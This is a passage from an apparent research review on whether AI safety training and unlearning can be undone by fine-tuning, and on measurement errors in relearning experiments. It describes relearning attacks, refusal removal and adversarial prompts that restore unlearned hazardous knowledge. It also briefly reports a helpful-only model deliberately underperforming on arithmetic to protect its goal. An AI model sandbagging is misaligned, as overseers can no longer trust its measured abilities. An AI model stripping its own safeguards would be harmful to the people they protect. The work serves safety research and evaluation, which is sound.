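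The models' probabilities revealed a lasting effect of safety training that wasn't visible in the safety rate. After the longest safe training and its reversal, one run with Gemma-2-2B still gave the tokens of the original safe answers about 40 percent more probability, on a geometric average, than the model did before safety training. A pull towards pre-training doesn't by itself explain why longer safety training should leave more behind after reversal. According to the theory, reversal changes how often the model gives safe answers without fully changing which safe answers it would give, and what remains of the earlier training speeds up retraining.

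Huang and colleagues don't measure the two forces directly, and they present their experiments only as consistent with the theory. The theory covers ordinary fine-tuning on limited data, and it assumes that the effect of training on one example on the others stays roughly stable. Alignment at a large company involves much more data and other training methods.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that fine-tuning can pull models back towards their pre-trained behaviour. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on harmless instructions, using either the fifth of the examples with the largest gradients or a fifth with moderate gradients. The large-gradient examples left the models' outputs closer to those of the pre-trained versions than the moderate-gradient examples did, with a KL divergence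 of 0.14 versus 0.18 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.51 versus 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B. They also made the models easier to attack. Harmful prompts succeeded against Qwen 2.1 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 5.8 percent after moderate-gradient training and 18.4 percent after large-gradient training.

The evidence about mechanism is weaker. Bach and colleagues checked whether the large gradients pointed from the aligned weights back towards the pre-trained ones. In parts of the final layer they did so somewhat more than other gradients, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. But those parts differed between the two models, and the middle layers showed no effect. Many of the large-gradient examples were also questions with very short answers, unlike the long replies the models normally gave, so this difference in format may explain some of the drift. The experiment also didn't vary how much alignment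 training the models had received, so it can't show whether more alignment speeds reversal.

### Models that go on refusing

Helpful-only training doesn't always remove refusals. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* tested helpful-only versions of several models, including three of Anthropic's Claude models. Most complied with almost all harmful requests. But the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused on several tests, including StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes refused too. Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, still declined some questions on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

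Models that complied with harmful requests sometimes still showed effects of their earlier training. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx about harmful answers the models had just given, both often expressed regret and called the answers inappropriate. So did models that the researchers had trained by rewarding compliance with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues similarly found that changing the most visible behaviour left related behaviour in place.

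These cases show that reversing alignment isn't always quick and complete, but they don't measure how hard it is. The training of the existing helpful-only models isn't public, so Sonnet 4.5's refusals might reflect safety training that was hard to undo or helpful-only training that was too light. Removing refusals also doesn't guarantee that a model will score as high as it can. When a high score would endanger its goal, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did worse on simple arithmetic more often than the ordinary version did.

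The same researchers also trained open base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics problems. Some of the resulting models often refused harmful requests, although this training included no refusals. Similarly, Huang and colleagues left Qwen3-8B-Base out of their safety tests because its released version already included safety alignment. The compression argument concerns a return to the distribution left by pre-training, which needn't make a model comply if that distribution already favours refusing.

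## Whether learning to avoid a skill builds features for it

If rebound is real, alignment training must leave something in the weights that later training in the opposite direction can use. One candidate is a contrastive feature, an internal signal that distinguishes material involving the target skill from other material. A model that refuses questions about pathogens but answers questions about baking needs some such signal to tell them apart. According to this explanation, suppression builds or sharpens the signal, and relearning then reuses it to trigger an answer instead of a refusal.

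If this is right, suppression could help an attacker relearn the skill, which is worse than failing to remove it. How much it could help depends on what the signal separates.

### What a reversed signal can do

Suppose that before suppression a model gives each possible answer $a$ to a question $x$ a score $g(x,a)$, and picks the answer with the highest score. Refusal training adds a signal $c(x)$, which is 1 for questions on the hazardous subject and 0 for all others, and uses it to lower the scores of all real answers by an amount $s$:

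$$f(x,a) = g(x,a) - s\,c(x).$$

If $s$ is large enough, a refusal outscores every answer. Fine-tuning can bring $s$ down quickly, because one change affects every question on the subject at once. At $s = 0$ the attacker has the original model back. Fine-tuning can even make $s$ negative, so that the model refuses less often than it did before suppression. But for any two answers to the same question,

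$$f(x,a_1) - f(x,a_2) = g(x,a_1) - g(x,a_2),$$

whatever the value of $s$. The signal cancels out, so it can't help the model pick the right answer. It carries at most one bit of information per question, while choosing among four equally likely options takes two.

The signal would be more useful if it also depended on the answer. Gradient ascent trains on the hazardous text itself. If it left a signal $c(x,a)$ that was 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, reversing the signal's sign would make the model choose right answers, even if it had only been guessing before. The explanation is therefore more plausible for methods whose forget set contains the skill than for methods that only train refusals.

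### The Waluigi effect

An informal version of the idea dates from 2023, when Nardo published *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an online essay about chatbots. Nardo claimed that training a language model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. (Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games.)

One of Nardo's arguments treats a chatbot's character as a list of traits, each with a number attached, such as +0.8 for "polite" and −0.7 for "racist". Specifying what politeness is takes a great deal of information, but specifying its direction may take only one bit. If $K$ stands for the length of the shortest description, then

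$$K(\text{opposite} \mid \text{character}) \ll K(\text{opposite}).$$

Once training has found the polite character, changing only a few signs produces the rude one. Nardo's other arguments are about the text models learn from. Rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests somebody there will discuss them. Stories also tend to pair a hero with a villain who has the opposite traits.

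A weakness of the argument from description length is that the information a model needs to specify a trait depends on what it has already learned. A model trained on much of the internet has learned what politeness is before anyone trains it to be polite, so rudeness was already easy to specify. Nardo partly allows for this by suggesting a measure of complexity relative to the model's expectations. On that measure, training towards a familiar trait should do little to make its opposite easier to specify.

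Nardo also conjectured that a model will eventually switch to the opposite character in a long conversation, because a rebel can pretend to be loyal while a loyal character never acts like a rebel. Commenters on the essay pointed out a mistake. Suppose a loyal character always writes "A", a rebel writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and the two characters are equally likely at first. Each "A" doubles the odds that the character is loyal, so the chance of ever seeing a "B" approaches 50 percent, not 100. One person conceded in a reply that the original argument was "sloppy". Others defended the conclusion, arguing that a model with limited memory loses the early evidence of loyalty. Another reader doubted that sign changes were the cause, since fictional plots could produce the same behaviour, and thought a clever experiment could distinguish the two explanations.

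In 2023, the main evidence that training a model towards one behaviour makes the opposite easier to prompt was erratic behaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which poor fine-tuning might also explain. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) formalised a mechanism for this effect by treating a model as a combination of several personas and working out how they change when training constrains the whole. This may show how the effect could arise, but it doesn't show that a suppressed skill is easier to relearn, because a model could be easy to prompt into the opposite behaviour and still be slow to learn a skill.

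### The mathematics of reversal

A more precise argument comes from the overtraining reversal effect, which psychologists have studied in animals for decades. In this effect, animals that keep practising a task long after mastering it learn the reversed task in fewer trials than animals that stopped earlier. Researchers disagree about how widely this holds across species and tasks.

In *Do Mice Grok?* (2024), Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues reanalysed recordings from the smell cortex of four mice that had learned to tell one target odour from hundreds of others. The mice mastered the task in about eight days and then trained for 18 more. Their behaviour barely changed during the extra training, but their brain activity for target and non-target odours became more distinct. Kumar and colleagues suggest that an animal with well-separated features can learn the reversed task by keeping the features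 and changing only its response to them.

Their derivation applies this idea to a neural network. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of features that the network computes for an input $x$, and let its output be $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. The features stay fixed, and training changes only the readout weights $w$, in small steps that reduce the squared error. A change that corrects one example also affects every example with similar features. The matrix $K$ records these similarities, with entries $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$. If $e(t)$ lists the errors on all training examples at time $t$, then

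$$\frac{de}{dt} = -Ke, \qquad e(t) = \exp(-Kt)\,e(0).$$

Suppose the first task had the labels $y$, so the reversed task has the labels $-y$. For a network whose outputs start at zero, the squared error on the reversed task is

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = y^\top \exp(-2Kt)\,y.$$

In the simplest case, $K$ only scales $y$ by a factor $\lambda$, so every error shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$. The rate $\lambda$ measures how well the features align with the task. It is high when examples with the same label have similar features and examples with different labels have dissimilar ones. Since $K(-y) = \lambda(-y)$, the reversed task has the same rate, so features that align with a task align equally well with its reverse.

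The time needed to shrink an error from $e_0$ to $\varepsilon$ has the same form as for the toy network with two weights, with $\lambda$ in place of $b^2$:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{e_0}{\varepsilon}.$$

A model trained to avoid something starts further from an attacker's goal than a model with no training on the task. Suppose the attacker wants an output of +1. The avoidance-trained model outputs −1, an error of 2, while the untrained model outputs 0, an error of 1. Suppose also that the error shrinks exponentially during retraining, at a rate of 1 for the untrained model, and that avoidance training has raised the other model's rate to 5. The avoidance-trained model gets its error down to 0.1 in $\ln(20)/5 = 0.60$ time units, and the untrained one takes $\ln(10)/1 = 2.30$. The worse start matters little because the decay is exponential, and any rate above 1.3 would have made the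 avoidance-trained model faster.

Kumar and colleagues also ran the experiment on a small artificial network. They trained it to tell one simulated odour from 200 others, then swapped the labels and retrained only the readout weights. It learned the swapped task faster than a network with random weights, which never reached a low test error when only its readout weights were trained.

However, a network with random weights is a very weak baseline, and the swapped task needed no information that the first task hadn't supplied. Most hazardous skills require information that learning to avoid them doesn't supply. For example, a model may learn to decline questions about growing a pathogen from refusals that contain none of the steps.

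### If the features were there already

In the worked example, the slower model had poor features. But an attacker would otherwise use the original model, which needed good features to have the skill. Suppose the original also has a rate of 5 and already outputs +1 where the attacker wants +1. Suppression changes this output to −1 and leaves the features unchanged. The suppressed model then needs 0.60 time units to recover, while the original needs none. Suppression has added no features here, and the suppressed model recovers quickly because it kept the ones the original already had.

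As in the toy network, suppression could help only by raising the rate. Suppose the original model outputs 0.5 where the attacker wants 1. At a rate of 5, it reduces its error from 0.5 to 0.1 in 0.32 time units. The suppressed model, which starts at −1, could reach the same error sooner only with a rate above 9.3. Suppression would therefore have to nearly double the alignment of features that pre-training had shaped with far more data. That seems unlikely, except perhaps for skills that the pre-training data barely covered.

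A signal separating two kinds of material may often exist before any training to separate them. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of large letters composed of small copies of another letter, then used a linear classifier to identify each letter from an image network's activations. Even when the network had random weights, the classifier was right more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing.

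Training then made the property that the network was learning to recognise easier to read and other properties harder to read, though these could generally still be read with above-chance accuracy. When two properties predicted the correct label equally well, the networks favoured the one that had been easier to read before training. The other sometimes became harder to read than it had been in the random network.

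Something similar could happen in avoidance training, which would be the opposite of what the contrastive-feature explanation predicts. A model can probably recognise hazardous biology by its vocabulary, without the harder features it would need to answer questions about it. Learning to avoid the subject might then strengthen the features for vocabulary and weaken those the skill depends on. This is only an analogy, since Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks from random weights, and fine-tuning a language model may change its features much less.

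### Warnings that teach

A model can learn to do something from text that warns against it. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model on a mix of clean code and code with security flaws. One copy was trained on flawed code presented as correct, and another on flawed code surrounded by warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Enkhbayar then asked the copies to write ordinary functions, such as database queries, and counted how often the answers contained flaws.

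| Fine-tuning data | Answers with flawed code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Mentions of hacking in fiction and news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings made almost no difference. Every answer from the copy trained with them also contained the warning text, so it had learned to write the warning and then the code. All the percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers per copy. If so, the counts were 25 for direct training and 23 for warned training, and a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

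Enkhbayar also examined a second model, Gemma-2-2B, and found a feature associated with running code. Its activation was 150 to 180 when the model wrote flawed code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote safe code. This supports one part of the contrastive-feature explanation, that describing a thing and doing it can activate the same feature.

But the models in this study were trained to predict the flawed code like any other text, with no penalty for writing it, so they practised the skill with a label attached rather than learning to avoid it. Training on secure code alone was closer to pure avoidance, and it lowered the rate of flaws, but Enkhbayar didn't measure how fast that model would then learn to write flawed code. The descriptions without code raised the rate without showing the skill itself, but that result probably rests on ten answers against five, which could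 be chance.

Developers whose safety training data consists of complete hazardous answers with warnings attached may accidentally teach the model the skill they want it to avoid.

### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, taught models a behaviour and then suppressed it. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text, then added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, as zero to 25 percent of the total. They then reduced toxicity by several methods, including steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it runs, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer better answers over worse ones. The scores below measure the toxicity of the models' text from 0 to 100.

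| Treatment | Trained on clean data | Trained with 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |

The model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the clean model at first but less toxic after every treatment. DPO lowered its toxicity score by 22 points and the clean model's by less than three. Adding more toxic data helped only up to a point, and with steering, the best results came when it made up 10 percent of the training data. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text, especially the one trained with toxic data.

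Li and colleagues think that a model with little toxic data has no clear internal direction for toxicity. They measure the entanglement of a feature with direction $v_i$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where all the directions have length one. A high value means that the feature nearly shares its direction with another, so pushing on one also moves the other. In a toy network with more features than dimensions, the entanglement of a rare feature fell as its share of the training data rose. In the real models, linear classifiers detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average after training with 25 percent toxic data than after training on clean data alone. That is a small gain, but it was larger in the parts of the network that detected toxicity best, which are the parts that steering uses.

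So training towards a behaviour can build features that help later training move away from it. The contrastive-feature explanation requires the opposite, that training away from a behaviour builds features that help a model move towards it. This should be possible in principle, because the derivation above treats both directions alike. But Li and colleagues trained their models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of toxic text, while refusal training can consist mostly of short refusals, which provide much less material for building a feature. The original model has also already learned the skill from its training data, so it probably has the feature before suppression begins.

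### Recognising a subject without knowing it

Rathi and Radford's filtered models provide the clearest evidence that a model can recognize a subject without being skilled in it. Their models with token-level filtering scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Yet a linear classifier that read these models' activations could tell medical words from other words almost as well as one that read an unfiltered model's activations, and the difference shrank as the models grew. The filtered models therefore had a contrastive feature for medicine, even though they had learned hardly any medicine and had never been trained to avoid it.

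They then trained their largest models to refuse health questions with a single sentence and answer other questions normally. The model with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as health questions.

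This seems to conflict with the toxicity results, in which models needed exposure to a behaviour before training could control it well. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to what a model has to recognise. Toxic text mostly uses words that also appear in other training text, so the model has to learn what makes their use toxic. Many medical words are unfamiliar to a model trained on filtered data, so it can learn to refuse by distinguishing words it has trained on from words it hasn't.

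In a further test that supports this, classifiers had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models than in the unfiltered one, though they could separate medicine from everything else in both. If the signal only marks text as unfamiliar, reversing it might make the model attempt medical answers, but it wouldn't make them right. The signal might also not last long, since medical words stop being unfamiliar once the model trains on them.

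In the relearning experiment, the filtered models learned medicine without first being trained to refuse, so the study can't show whether learning to refuse medical questions would have made medicine easier to learn.

### A test on a model that never had the skill

The decisive test would take a model that was never taught the skill, give it only avoidance training, and then measure how fast it learns the skill. If it learned faster than a model without that training, the advantage couldn't come from an earlier skill that survived suppression, because the model never had one.

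The simplest version of the experiment uses three copies of a model that was never taught the target skill. One copy learns to refuse questions about the skill and to answer other questions normally. A control copy trains for just as long on the other questions alone. A second control learns to refuse questions about an unrelated subject, such as gardening. All three then train on material that teaches the target skill, each at its best learning rate, and the experimenter counts the tokens each needs to reach the same performance.

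If the copy that refused questions about the skill learned it faster than both controls, avoidance probably built something useful for learning it. If the copy that refused gardening questions learned the skill just as fast, the cause would be refusal training in general. Just before the second stage, an experimenter could also ablate the direction that separates the skill's material from other material. If that direction was responsible for the advantage, the advantage should shrink.

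The control that trains only on other questions is essential because fine-tuning a model on retain data alone can introduce knowledge of a forget set the model has never seen, as *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns. Results can also depend on whether the relearning data has the same format as the unlearning data, so the controls should train on data in the same format.

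Gradient ascent trains on the material the model is meant to avoid, so it needs one more comparison. With multiple-choice questions, an experimenter could train one copy of the model away from the right answers and another away from randomly chosen answers to the same questions. Both would learn to recognise the subject, but only the first would get information about which answers are right. If the first then learned the skill faster, the advantage would come from that information rather than from recognising the subject.

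No published experiment appears to have done exactly this. Rathi and Radford already had filtered models, a refusal-training procedure and a relearning test, so they would have needed only to run the refusal training before the relearning test and add the controls.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) comes closest to testing this. The researchers filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data, then applied circuit breaking to the filtered models. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on hazardous text point in directions unrelated to the original ones. To do this, the model has to distinguish hazardous text from other text, so under the contrastive-feature explanation it should later learn hazardous biology faster. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on hazardous papers, those with circuit breaking resisted learning the material about as well as those with filtering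 alone, and perhaps slightly better.

This counts against a large effect, at least for circuit breaking. A small effect could have been missed, because each result averages only four fine-tuning runs and because scrambled activations might slow learning enough to hide some benefit from a better signal. The filtered models were also imperfect controls for never having been taught the skill, since no filter catches everything.

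*Deep Ignorance* also describes how researchers tried to teach models false information about hazardous biology. They had another language model rewrite hazardous papers with errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of pre-training. Models trained on these texts seemed slightly slower to learn the real material later, but they often started with higher scores on a test of hazardous biology than models with filtering alone. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models find shortcuts in the test. This is plausible, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original version of the test, and the researchers may have missed some shortcuts when they tried to remove them. A higher start followed by slower learning is the opposite of what the contrastive-feature explanation predicts.

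## How measurement can create or hide faster relearning

The biology test used in *Deep Ignorance* contains shortcuts that let models score higher without knowing more biology. In relearning experiments, several measurement errors of this kind can make a suppressed model appear to relearn faster than it does, or hide that it relearns faster.

### Low scores near recovery

Two models may both answer a multiple-choice question wrong even if one gives the right answer a probability of 24 percent and the other gives it 1 percent. The first model needs only a small change to get the question right. Scores hide such differences most at the bottom of the scale, where successful suppression leaves a model.

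One of Marosi and Antal's molecule models had never received a training signal for closing rings, and it gave the correct closing digit a probability of 0.0004. Two updates after it began receiving that signal, the probability was 0.36.

They also tested what predicts how much training a model needs to acquire a withheld skill. They took 207 training runs whose starting models all scored near the floor, and compared the runs in pairs within each domain. Ranking by starting score ordered only 53 percent of the pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Ranking by a measure called logit distance ordered 85 percent correctly.

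Logit distance requires a reference model of the same size that trained on the skill from the start, with as large a share of the skill's examples as the later training will supply. Let $q_{\text{ref}}$ be the probability that the reference gave to correct answers at the point where it was as good at everything else as the model under test. If $q^*$ is the target probability, the logit distance is

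$$x = \ln\frac{q^*}{1-q^*} - \ln\frac{q_{\text{ref}}}{1-q_{\text{ref}}}.$$

A negative distance means a model with this much general ability would already have passed the target if it had trained on the skill. Each further unit below zero cut the training needed about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold in molecules.

Suppose the target is 0.6, and two models both score near zero. If their references reach 0.7 and 0.9, the distances are −0.44 and −1.79. If each one-unit decrease in distance cuts the training needed by a factor of ten, the first model needs about 22 times as much training as the second, although their scores are the same.

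All 207 runs began with models trained with little or no signal for the skill, so the 85 percent figure may not hold for suppressed models. Logit distance depends only on general ability and the target. A chess model that once had the skill and a matched control that never had it therefore have the same distance, although the first learns the skill much faster. The measure can help an experimenter choose a fair control, but it can't detect what survived suppression.

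### Gains from unequal starting scores

Researchers often report relearning as a gain, the score after the attack minus the score before it, so a model that starts lower has more room to gain. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, show how much the starting score can matter. They added a technique called MCU to an existing unlearning method to concentrate the method's changes on the less prominent directions in a model's activations. After unlearning cybersecurity material from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, they retrained it on 80 percent of that material and tested it on the other 20 percent.

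| Comparison | Method | Before attack | After attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal starts | Without MCU | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| Unequal starts | With MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |
| Matched starts | Without MCU | 23.6% | 38.9% | 15.3 |
| Matched starts | With MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% | 8.7 |

When the models start from different scores, the gain from the attack is 11.3 points smaller with MCU, but half of that difference comes from MCU's higher score before the attack. To correct for this, Xiao and colleagues saved both models after every epoch of unlearning, attacked every saved version and compared two that had started from almost the same score. The difference in gain shrank to 6.6 points, nearly all of it from MCU's lower score after the attack. On hazardous biology, MCU reduced the gain by 4 points whether or not the starting scores were matched.

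So MCU still helped, but on cybersecurity it helped less than the first comparison suggested. The evidence is also limited, because the held-out part contained only about 40 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions. A score of 20.2 percent is below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the first five points of recovery may require no knowledge.

A small gain is just as ambiguous. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a relearning attack on 11 versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after attempts at unlearning. Versions that unlearning had barely changed gained almost nothing because they had little to regain. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed also gained little. Two versions with targeted changes, made with RMU and a variant of it, gained 27 and 30 points. Judged by gains alone, the collapsed models would have looked the most secure,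 so collapse can conceal fast relearning. Checking general ability before and after the attack reveals the collapse.

### Fine-tuning that supplies the answers

Relearning data can teach a model the answers it is supposed to remember. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* tested for this with Phi-1.5, which had nothing to remember because it came out before the TOFU dataset existed. The researchers turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of its 200 fictitious authors. Fine-tuning Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on others.

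The training questions stood in for a retain set, so training on data outside the forget set can also raise the score. In a suppressed model, the same gain would have looked like recovered memory. The researchers attribute the gain to spurious correlations, patterns in the questions that help a model pick the right option. Each author had ten questions, so the model may also have learned something about the authors in the test, unless the split kept each author's questions together.

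The effect can be large in image classifiers. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, made networks forget one of 100 kinds of picture, and repeated this for ten kinds. Their control was a network trained from scratch without the forgotten kind. They attacked each network in two ways, first with five real pictures of the forgotten kind and then with no pictures. The attack without pictures generated random points in the network's activation space, picked the ones with the most uncertain classifications, and trained the final layer to label them as the missing kind. The table gives average accuracy on the forgotten kind.

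| Model | Before attack | With five pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-taught control | 0% | 39.6% | 46.7% |
| Continued training on other kinds | 0.1% | 26.3% | 33.5% |
| SalUn | 0% | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| DELETE | 0% | 55.0% | 61.4% |
| Bad Teacher | 0% | 88.3% | 97.1% |

Without the first row, the 41.1 percent for SalUn, one of the unlearning methods, would look like substantial relearning, but it is only 1.5 points more than the control learned from the same five pictures. The Bad Teacher model's 88.3 percent is far above the control, so that method did not remove everything. The control does surprisingly well without pictures because unfamiliar pictures often fall in regions where a classifier is uncertain, and labelling those regions catches many of them.

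Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the control's result from each model's, on a combined scale that also penalises damage to other kinds of picture. But in their main results they report only the largest difference among the ten kinds of picture, which favours positive findings. In the attack without pictures, they report the model with continued training as 0.25 above the control on this scale of 0 to 1, although its average accuracy was 13 points lower.

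In other cases, comparison with a control rules out reteaching as the source of most of the gain. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) took a one-billion-parameter Llama model unlearned with RMU and a control that had never been taught the forgotten answers, and trained both in the same way on TOFU's forget and retain sets. The control's score for how much of those answers it could reproduce rose only from 0.064 to 0.071. The RMU model's score rose from 0.105 to 0.742, so almost all of its gain was recovery.

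Splitting the forget set, as Deeb and Roger did, also helps. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports one test in which an attacker had part of the forget set. On one topic, the unlearned model answered none of 20 questions correctly before the attack, and the attack recovered little beyond the part supplied.

Prompts can carry information too. Łucki and colleagues' adversarial prompt, a string of 100 tokens placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's biology score to nearly 55 percent. *Inconclusive* estimates that such a string can hold about $100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. Specifying the right option for 55 percent of 1,300 four-choice questions takes about $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits, so the string could in principle contain those answers. However, 1,500 bits is only an upper limit, and the optimisation used fewer than ten questions, which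 can't reveal the answers to all the others.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers overtrained a small Llama model on the whole test, then used it and seven questions to optimise a string. Placing this string before the questions raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The researchers take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the string may only have drawn out knowledge already in the model. Optimising a second string on the ordinary model would help separate these explanations.

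### Learning how to answer

Some of what returns after fine-tuning is skill at taking the test. A model can learn to reply with a single letter, or regain that habit, without learning any biology. The *Inconclusive* researchers checked for this by scoring the same multiple-choice questions in two ways. In letter scoring, the model sees the four options and its answer is the most probable of the letters A to D. In text scoring, it sees only the question $q$, and its answer is the option $a$ with the highest average log-probability per token,

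$$\arg\max_a \; \frac{1}{|a|}\log P(a \mid q),$$

where $|a|$ is the option's length in tokens.

Fine-tuning tended to bring unlearned models back to the original model's accuracy on hazardous biology when they were tested with letter scoring. It didn't when they were tested with text scoring, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. Accuracy with the adversarial prompt was 53.9 percent under letter scoring and 26.3 percent when the model had to write its answers. Letter scoring may therefore overstate how much knowledge has returned. But text scoring can miss knowledge that a model has trouble putting into words, so neither result is decisive alone.

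*Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025), from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data, describes similar disagreements between measures. Unlearning could look successful on one measure but not on another for the same model, and the disagreement grew with model size.

Format can also hide relearning. *Inconclusive* took one model that had unlearned biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from papers, and fine-tuned each on retain data in both formats. Relearning tended to take fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning, which is consistent with the earlier result that sentence form matters more than topic. An evaluator who doesn't know how the developer suppressed the skill could therefore choose the wrong format and overestimate the safeguard. An experiment should try several formats for both relearning and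 testing, and include questions in the same format on an unrelated subject. If the score on those questions rises equally, the model is probably learning the format.

### Settings that change the winner

The choice of training data can change which unlearning method appears harder to reverse. In Chen and colleagues' tests with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, training on retain data brought the reproduction score to 0.123 after RMU and 0.331 after gradient ascent. When the data also included the forget set, the scores were 0.755 after RMU and 0.497 after gradient ascent. An evaluator who trained only on retain data would conclude that RMU was harder to reverse than gradient ascent.

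Relearning also depends on which weights the attacker trains. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that LoRA recovered more than full fine-tuning on a fully unlearned model, and did so faster. McKinney and colleagues' full fine-tuning had seemed stronger than Dang and colleagues' LoRA, so neither method is always the stronger attack.

Using the same learning rate for every model can make one look slow just because the rate doesn't suit it. Rathi and Radford avoided this by choosing the best rate for each model. But some ratios are stable across training settings. Marosi and Antal varied the batch size (the amount of text per update) and the learning rate, and at all five settings a small chess model needed 11.0 to 12.7 times as many tokens to learn the arbitrary rule as to learn the real one.

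The absolute amount of training needed to relearn depends more on how one counts it. With a batch a quarter as large, the longer chess runs needed only 1.1 to 1.65 times as many tokens, but 4.3 to 6.6 times as many steps. Counting the optimizer's warm-up can also hide a difference between models. An optimizer is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, and many optimizers need some steps to estimate suitable step sizes. If one model relearns in 2 steps and another in 20, adding 50 warm-up steps to both gives 52 and 70, which hides most of the tenfold difference.

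Very fast relearning is hard to time. In 46 of Marosi and Antal's 53 runs with the board game Othello, the model reached the target within five steps. They left these runs out of their estimates of how much training relearning takes because they couldn't measure the differences. The one-step lead in Rupa and Andy's test with a secret sentence is an extreme example of this problem. Smaller batches would give finer measurements.

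Stopping training at a fixed point causes another problem, because recovery often peaks partway through. In one comparison in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, training on less closely related text overtook training on the most closely related text after two steps, so which text appeared to restore more depended on when training stopped. Reporting each run's best score avoids missing a peak but favours models whose scores fluctuate more. Xiao and colleagues reduce this bias by averaging scores over several epochs before taking the maximum.

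*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) avoids a single stopping point by adding up the errors over 100 epochs of relearning, at several step sizes. If $a_e$ is the accuracy on the forgotten data after epoch $e$, the delay is

$$\sum_{e=1}^{100}(1-a_e).$$

This uses the whole curve, but a low start raises the sum even if the model then learns quickly. Two curves that cross can also have the same sum.

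How fast relearning appears also depends on the target accuracy. Marosi and Antal trained a seven-billion-parameter model on data that kept only 3 percent of the usual text about the programming language Rust, and then returned it to unfiltered data. Its accuracy on Rust terms was well below that of an unfiltered model. It closed half of this gap with 2.1 percent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from random weights. Closing three quarters took 3.4 percent, and closing nine tenths took 13 percent. But the model had already seen some Rust text that passed the filter. With that text included, the shares are 28, 13 and 18 percent, respectively.

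Relearning speed also varies by chance. Marosi and Antal restored the training signal for country capitals to two seven-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed. One reached the target with 1.8 percent of the tokens needed when training from random weights, and the other with 1.1 percent. When each model is run only once, a difference of this size is not evidence about the effect of suppression.

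### An original that could have done better

A relearned model can seem to surpass the original because the original's test score understated its ability. For example, an original that could answer 70 percent of the questions correctly but refuses a tenth of those scores 63 percent. If relearning after suppression also removes the refusals, the score rises to 70 percent, although fine-tuning the original could have raised its score by the same amount.

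Xiao and colleagues report a result that could lead readers to make this mistake. Their original model scored 64.0 percent on hazardous biology, and after unlearning by gradient ascent and then relearning, it scored 69.0. They report no score for the original after the same training. The 69.0 is also the best smoothed score from a long run, while the 64.0 comes from the model before any training. The test has about 29 questions, so a five-point difference is less than two questions. On cybersecurity, the relearned model scored 57.0 percent, below the original's 57.6, and on the years of historical events it scored 64.0, below the original's 68.4.

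Giving the original model the same training corrects this error only if the experimenters also select its best score in the same way. The fairest comparison is with an original model that already follows the test's format and doesn't refuse.

### What a never-taught control removes

The errors differ in direction, and a never-taught control corrects only some of them.

| Error | Effect on apparent relearning | Does a never-taught control remove it? |
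|---|---|---|
| Comparing gains from unequal starts | Exaggerates it for the lower starter | Only if the starting scores match |
| General collapse | Conceals it | No |
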